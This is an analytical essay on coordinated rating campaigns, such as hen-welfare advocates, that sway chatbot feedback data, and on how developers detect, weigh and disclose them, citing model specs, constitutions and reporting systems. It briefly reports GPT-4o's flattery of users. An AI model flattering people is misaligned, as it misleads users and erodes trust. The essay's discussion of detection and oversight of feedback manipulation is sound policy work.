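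The advocates' ratings are the hardest case because they do well on every test except fairness. The advocates rate answers according to their real preferences, and it isn't their fault that other users don't rate answers. Similarly, a political party does nothing wrong by persuading its supporters to vote when the other party's supporters stay at home. The developer is mistaken if it treats the people who rate answers as a representative sample of all the chatbot's users.

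But the campaign is harder to defend if the advocates know about that mistake and depend on it. Suppose an organiser expects the company to conclude that most users want chatbots to defend hens, knows that this is false, and keeps the campaign quiet so that nobody corrects it. Although every rating is honest and every account is real, the organiser is using a flaw in the company's reasoning to get a result that the company would otherwise reject. That meets Christiano's definition of wrongful manipulation. If the organiser tells the company about the campaign and roughly how many people have joined, the company can at least take it into account, which makes the same 500 clicks much easier to defend.

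## What should a developer do about a suspected campaign?

Suppose users normally leave about 250 ratings a week on a chatbot's answers about hens that have stopped laying, and 40 percent of those ratings favour keeping the hen. One week they leave 750, and the 500 extra ratings all favour keeping her, which raises the share to 80 percent. An analyst at the company notices the jump before anyone has trained the model on the ratings.

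Chance can't explain a weekly count of 750. If people rated independently, the count would usually stay within about 32 of 250 and would practically never get that high. But this proves only that something made many people rate in the same week. The cause could be a campaign, a television documentary about hens, or a new version of the chatbot that gives worse answers.

### What the analyst can learn from the ratings

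A developer can compare the number of ratings with the number of conversations. Suppose 25,000 conversations about hens usually produce 250 ratings, or one per 100, and the ratings then triple to 750. If conversations have also tripled, more people are interested in the subject and they rate as often as before. If conversations have risen only to 25,500, nearly every additional conversation probably ended in a rating, so those users may well have come to leave ratings.

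Other signs are easier to misread.

| What the analyst sees | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Most extra ratings arrive within two hours | Something prompted people to act together | A news story, a new model, or a change to the rating button |
| Many accounts are new | Sockpuppets | Newcomers who joined because they care about the subject |
| Comments repeat the same phrases | A script | People quoting the same video or article |
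| Someone publicly asked for such ratings | An open campaign | The raters may never have seen the request |
| The accounts rate only answers about hens | Recruits with one aim | Hen keepers who use the chatbot for little else |

The absence of a sign proves little either, because someone running sockpuppets can use old accounts, and a language model can word each participant's comment differently.

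The analyst also shouldn't count the signs as separate pieces of evidence. One popular video could produce the sudden timing, the repeated phrases and the narrow topic, even if it never mentioned the thumbs buttons. Suppose each of these signs is five times as likely during a campaign as at other times. The three would multiply the odds of a campaign by 125 if they were independent, but by little more than five if one video caused them all.

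Even strong evidence of coordination doesn't show that the raters are insincere, because it shows how similarly they behave, not whether each rating matches the rater's own opinion. A public request gives some idea of the organiser's motives, but not those of the people who respond. To test sincerity, the company could ask some of the raters to compare two new answers about a duck with a limp. People who care about animals would probably choose the answer that helps the duck, while someone following a script about hens might choose at random. A hired rater who understood the client's aim would still pass this test.

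### The cost of a false alarm

Software that looks for sockpuppets can be very accurate and still flag mostly real people. Suppose a million accounts rate answers, and 500 of them are sockpuppets. A detector that catches 90 percent of sockpuppets and wrongly flags 1 percent of real people would flag 450 sockpuppets and nearly 10,000 real people. About 96 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

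Checking only the accounts that rated answers about hens would avoid most of those errors, but the 1 percent error rate might no longer apply. Sincere advocates who follow the same advice resemble sockpuppets in their timing, wording and choice of topic, so the detector might flag most of them. The developer would need to measure the detector's error rate on genuine campaigns, but it can seldom be sure which campaigns were genuine. Even after a detailed study of the Metacritic dispute, researchers could not confirm how many of the reviews were fake.

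These mistakes harm real users. Suppose an update makes a chatbot's descriptions of pictures worse, and blind users discuss the problem on a mailing list. Many of them then give the descriptions a thumbs down in the same week, often with similar comments, and some open accounts to do so. A filter that discarded their ratings would remove the best evidence of the fault, which few other users would notice.

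### From the alarm to a decision

Developers seldom retrain a model within hours, so the analyst can hold back the week's ratings on hens and let colleagues investigate before she judges the raters. If a complaint turns out to be genuine, the developer can still act on it later.

If the company eventually trains on four weeks of ratings, including three ordinary weeks, the result depends on how it treats the unusual one.

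| Treatment of the unusual week | Share for keeping the hen over four weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm and use every rating | 60% | 500 people reverse the result |
| Count each rating as a third, to match the usual weekly total | 50% | Ordinary raters also lose two-thirds of their influence that week |
| Discard the week, as Valve does on Steam | 40% | The company loses 250 ordinary ratings and any real complaint |

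Ignoring the alarm is reasonable when the topic already has so many ratings that 500 more make little difference. It also saves staff from investigating false alarms. A company that monitors 1,000 topics, with a 1 percent weekly chance of a false alarm on each, will get about ten a week.

A random sample of users can show which answer users in general prefer, if enough of those invited reply. Sampling costs more than adjusting weights, and most of the sample may know nothing about hens. A majority for soup wouldn't show that the chatbot had given good advice.

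Someone has to read the answers that the campaigners are complaining about. A reviewer might find that the chatbot had told people to kill hens that were only moulting, a period when healthy hens often stop laying. The company should correct that error whether five people complained or 500. If the facts are right, the reviewer can compare the answers with the company's written principles. An answer that breaks them is a training fault. If the principles are unclear, the company can rewrite them. If the chatbot is following a clear principle, the campaigners are asking for a different one. This review takes skilled staff, who are not independent because they work for the company.

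The company could then publish what it did, for example that it corrected the advice on moulting but kept its usual answer to requests for soup recipes. But other groups would learn that a burst of ratings gets attention, and people who disagree might organise a counter-campaign. If the company says nothing, though, the advocates may assume nobody listened and recruit more raters. Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to discuss with the public what language models are for, instead of only adjusting answers to users' preferences.

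In the hen case, the developer should probably hold the ratings, read the answers, correct any errors, and sample users only if the remaining dispute is about preferences. This gives the advocates a hearing without letting their numbers give them extra influence.

### Ratings as an alarm, values in a document

That approach uses ratings to find problems and a written document to decide what the chatbot should value. Its main advantage is that a campaign can draw attention to a subject without automatically changing the model. The developer also has to make any change of principle explicit. OpenAI defends its Model Spec partly on these grounds in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), saying that a public statement of intended behaviour helps people tell a bug from a deliberate choice. It adds that a more intelligent model would still need guidance, because intelligence doesn't settle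 which trade-offs between values to make.

But a company's staff write the document, and far fewer people can influence them than can press a feedback button. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send comments but have no vote. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that even inviting users to deliberate about a model's rules would leave the balance of power between users and companies largely unchanged.

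A written principle can also be hard to apply. OpenAI gives the example of a line from the Spec that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could interpret very differently. Even when the document's meaning is clear, a model may not follow it. OpenAI says training can lag behind revisions of the Spec or teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

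Ratings may work better for a chatbot's manner, since no document can specify the right tone for every conversation. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026 by retiring most of the Spec's detailed style guidance and letting style adapt to people's preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the material removed as style guidance included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he doesn't consider matters of style. Developers could disagree in the same way about a sentence on the hen's welfare. One might treat it as a friendly touch that ratings can encourage, while another might see it as a moral position that only the document should settle.

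Relying on a document would also give campaigners more reason to lobby the people who write it, and a well-connected charity may do that better than 500 ordinary users.

### What developers have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The company trained an experimental model on the result. Claude 3, a commercial model, also got its principle on disability rights from the project.

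The current constitution had a smaller group of outside advisers. Its acknowledgements name fifteen external reviewers, including two Catholic clergymen (Willison, 2026). According to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. The report doesn't connect their replies to any change in the constitution.

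The constitution includes concern for animal welfare, but it also says Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that a small nudge could affect society. Claude should also volunteer information that a user would probably welcome. A soup recipe with a brief note about moulting in hens would fit these principles, but a lecture on veganism probably wouldn't. Anthropic may add more specific guidelines, which must not conflict with the constitution. It may publish some of these and use others mainly in training, so campaigners might change a guideline without finding out.

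OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, for *Collective alignment* (2025), its largest published exercise of this kind. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good reply.

The researchers then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure only roughly measures support for the Spec, because the model had already been trained on human preference data and a different model might have interpreted the Spec differently.

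Agreement with the Spec is also different from influence over it. The researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, either by hand or with a model that searched for patterns. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set the rest aside on principle or because they were impractical. They were less willing to change the Spec's higher-ranking rules. They also weighed risks that someone judging a single answer wouldn't see, such as the risk that a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation. The researchers did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

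A campaign would struggle to take over an exercise like this, because the company chooses the participants and the prompts. For the same reason, participants can't easily raise a neglected subject. If OpenAI's prompts don't mention hens, 1,000 people who care about hens will have no chance to say so. Requiring everyone to read English also excluded most of the world. But OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can check how it interpreted the answers.

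OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in both philosophy and practice.

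Animal advocates would probably find the Spec less helpful than Claude's constitution. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default, though a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", which may or may not include hens. In March, OpenAI gave the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A reply that insists on an ethical justification before helping violates the Spec. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that made a cook justify eating the hen would also violate it. Anthropic could therefore conclude from the same 500 ratings that Claude had neglected one of its principles, while OpenAI could conclude that ChatGPT had followed the Spec.

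OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes since it first published the Spec in 2024. It doesn't say what share of suggestions it accepted, so campaigners can't judge how likely theirs are to be accepted.

### Pooling individual reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system that starts with users' experiences, whereas company consultations usually start with the company's questions. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a problem at any time. An administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns, and act when the evidence met some condition. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity.

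The idea draws on the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. One report of an illness after a vaccination proves little, but an unusually large number of reports of the same illness gives officials a reason to investigate. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart. Researchers later used the pooled reports to show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

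By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which has to reply. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or new law resulting from study of the complaints as a whole. In the hen case, a company might similarly apologise to 500 people one by one and never notice that most of them had asked about moulting birds.

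A report could include the conversation and the user's explanation, which would give the company much more information than a thumbs down. Reports from a campaign would also do less damage than its ratings, because they would prompt an investigation instead of training the model directly. Dai and colleagues describe a statistical method for testing the evidence repeatedly as reports arrive while keeping the risk of a false alarm below a chosen level. But the method relies on assumptions about how much reporting rates differ between groups, and campaigners try to make one group report more.

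Dai and colleagues take seriously the danger that people will game a reporting system, and they mention review-bombing. They think only a working system can show how bad the problem would be. People may also not know that they can report something, or may find reporting too much trouble. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public reporting system in mainstream use for AI.

Complaints on social media are a poor substitute. Dai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's flattery drew a quick response partly because it affected many kinds of user and led to funny or alarming posts that spread through likes and reposts on X. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT. Their posts read as separate personal stories, and OpenAI had not published a response devoted to the problem when Dai and colleagues wrote. They acknowledge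 that the crises were also harder to address than flattery, which OpenAI could reduce by restoring an earlier model.

Who runs the system matters a lot. A developer has the most information and can fix the model, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside body can use publicity or the courts, but it sees only what people send it and may run out of money. In a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, volunteers reported YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had led it to change its algorithm. An animal charity collecting reports about hens would have its own interest in which ones to believe.

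### Judging one's own critics

A developer that decides whether a campaign is legitimate is judging its own critics. It may be tempted to call ratings manipulation only when it dislikes them. Even an honest analyst may look harder for sockpuppets when a campaign's demands would be expensive to meet. The developer also chooses which figures to publish, as in OpenAI's dispute with the #Keep4o movement over how many people still used GPT-4o.

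The developer has to judge which ratings to train on. If it trains on every rating, it lets whoever organises best decide, and if it ignores them all, it relies entirely on its own staff. But it can make its decisions easier for other people to check.

A developer could publish its rules before a dispute begins, including what will make it hold ratings back and what evidence would persuade it to use them. The rules should apply equally to bursts of praise, since favourable ratings can also distort a reward model. Publishing exact thresholds would help people who run sockpuppets, so the developer could keep those private and show them to an outside reviewer.

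The company could also keep a public log of the campaigns it finds. An entry for the hen case might give the week, the topic, the approximate number of ratings, whether the accounts appeared to be real, and what the company did. Steam offers a partial model, because the reviews that Valve excludes stay visible. A chatbot developer couldn't publish private conversations, but it could report totals. The log would let outsiders see whether the company discounted its critics more often than its admirers.

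Outside reviewers could check a sample of these decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results. Similar procedures could cover campaigns by users, which are outside the pilot's scope.

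Changes to the constitution need scrutiny too. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic promise to consult Amanda Askell, the constitution's lead author, and the latest Claude Opus model about every amendment, and to say publicly if it overrules either. The public would learn of some internal disagreements but would still have no say, because Askell works for Anthropic and Claude Opus is its model.

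Appeals are harder to arrange. A user can't appeal unless she knows that the company discounted her rating, and a company that makes feedback anonymous, as Anthropic does, can't easily tell her. An organiser could appeal for the whole group, with some members volunteering to confirm that they are real people and rated honestly. Someone outside the team that made the decision should hear the appeal. Meta's Oversight Board does something similar for moderation decisions.

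As of late 2026, developers are more open about the values they want their models to have than about how they treat coordinated feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing those values, and Microsoft published its own in September. None of the three appears to publish a log of rating campaigns or offer an appeal to people whose ratings it discounts. If the company in the example did neither and the chatbot's answers about hens stayed the same, the advocates couldn't tell whether the company had mistaken them for sockpuppets, considered their complaint and disagreed, or never noticed the ratings.
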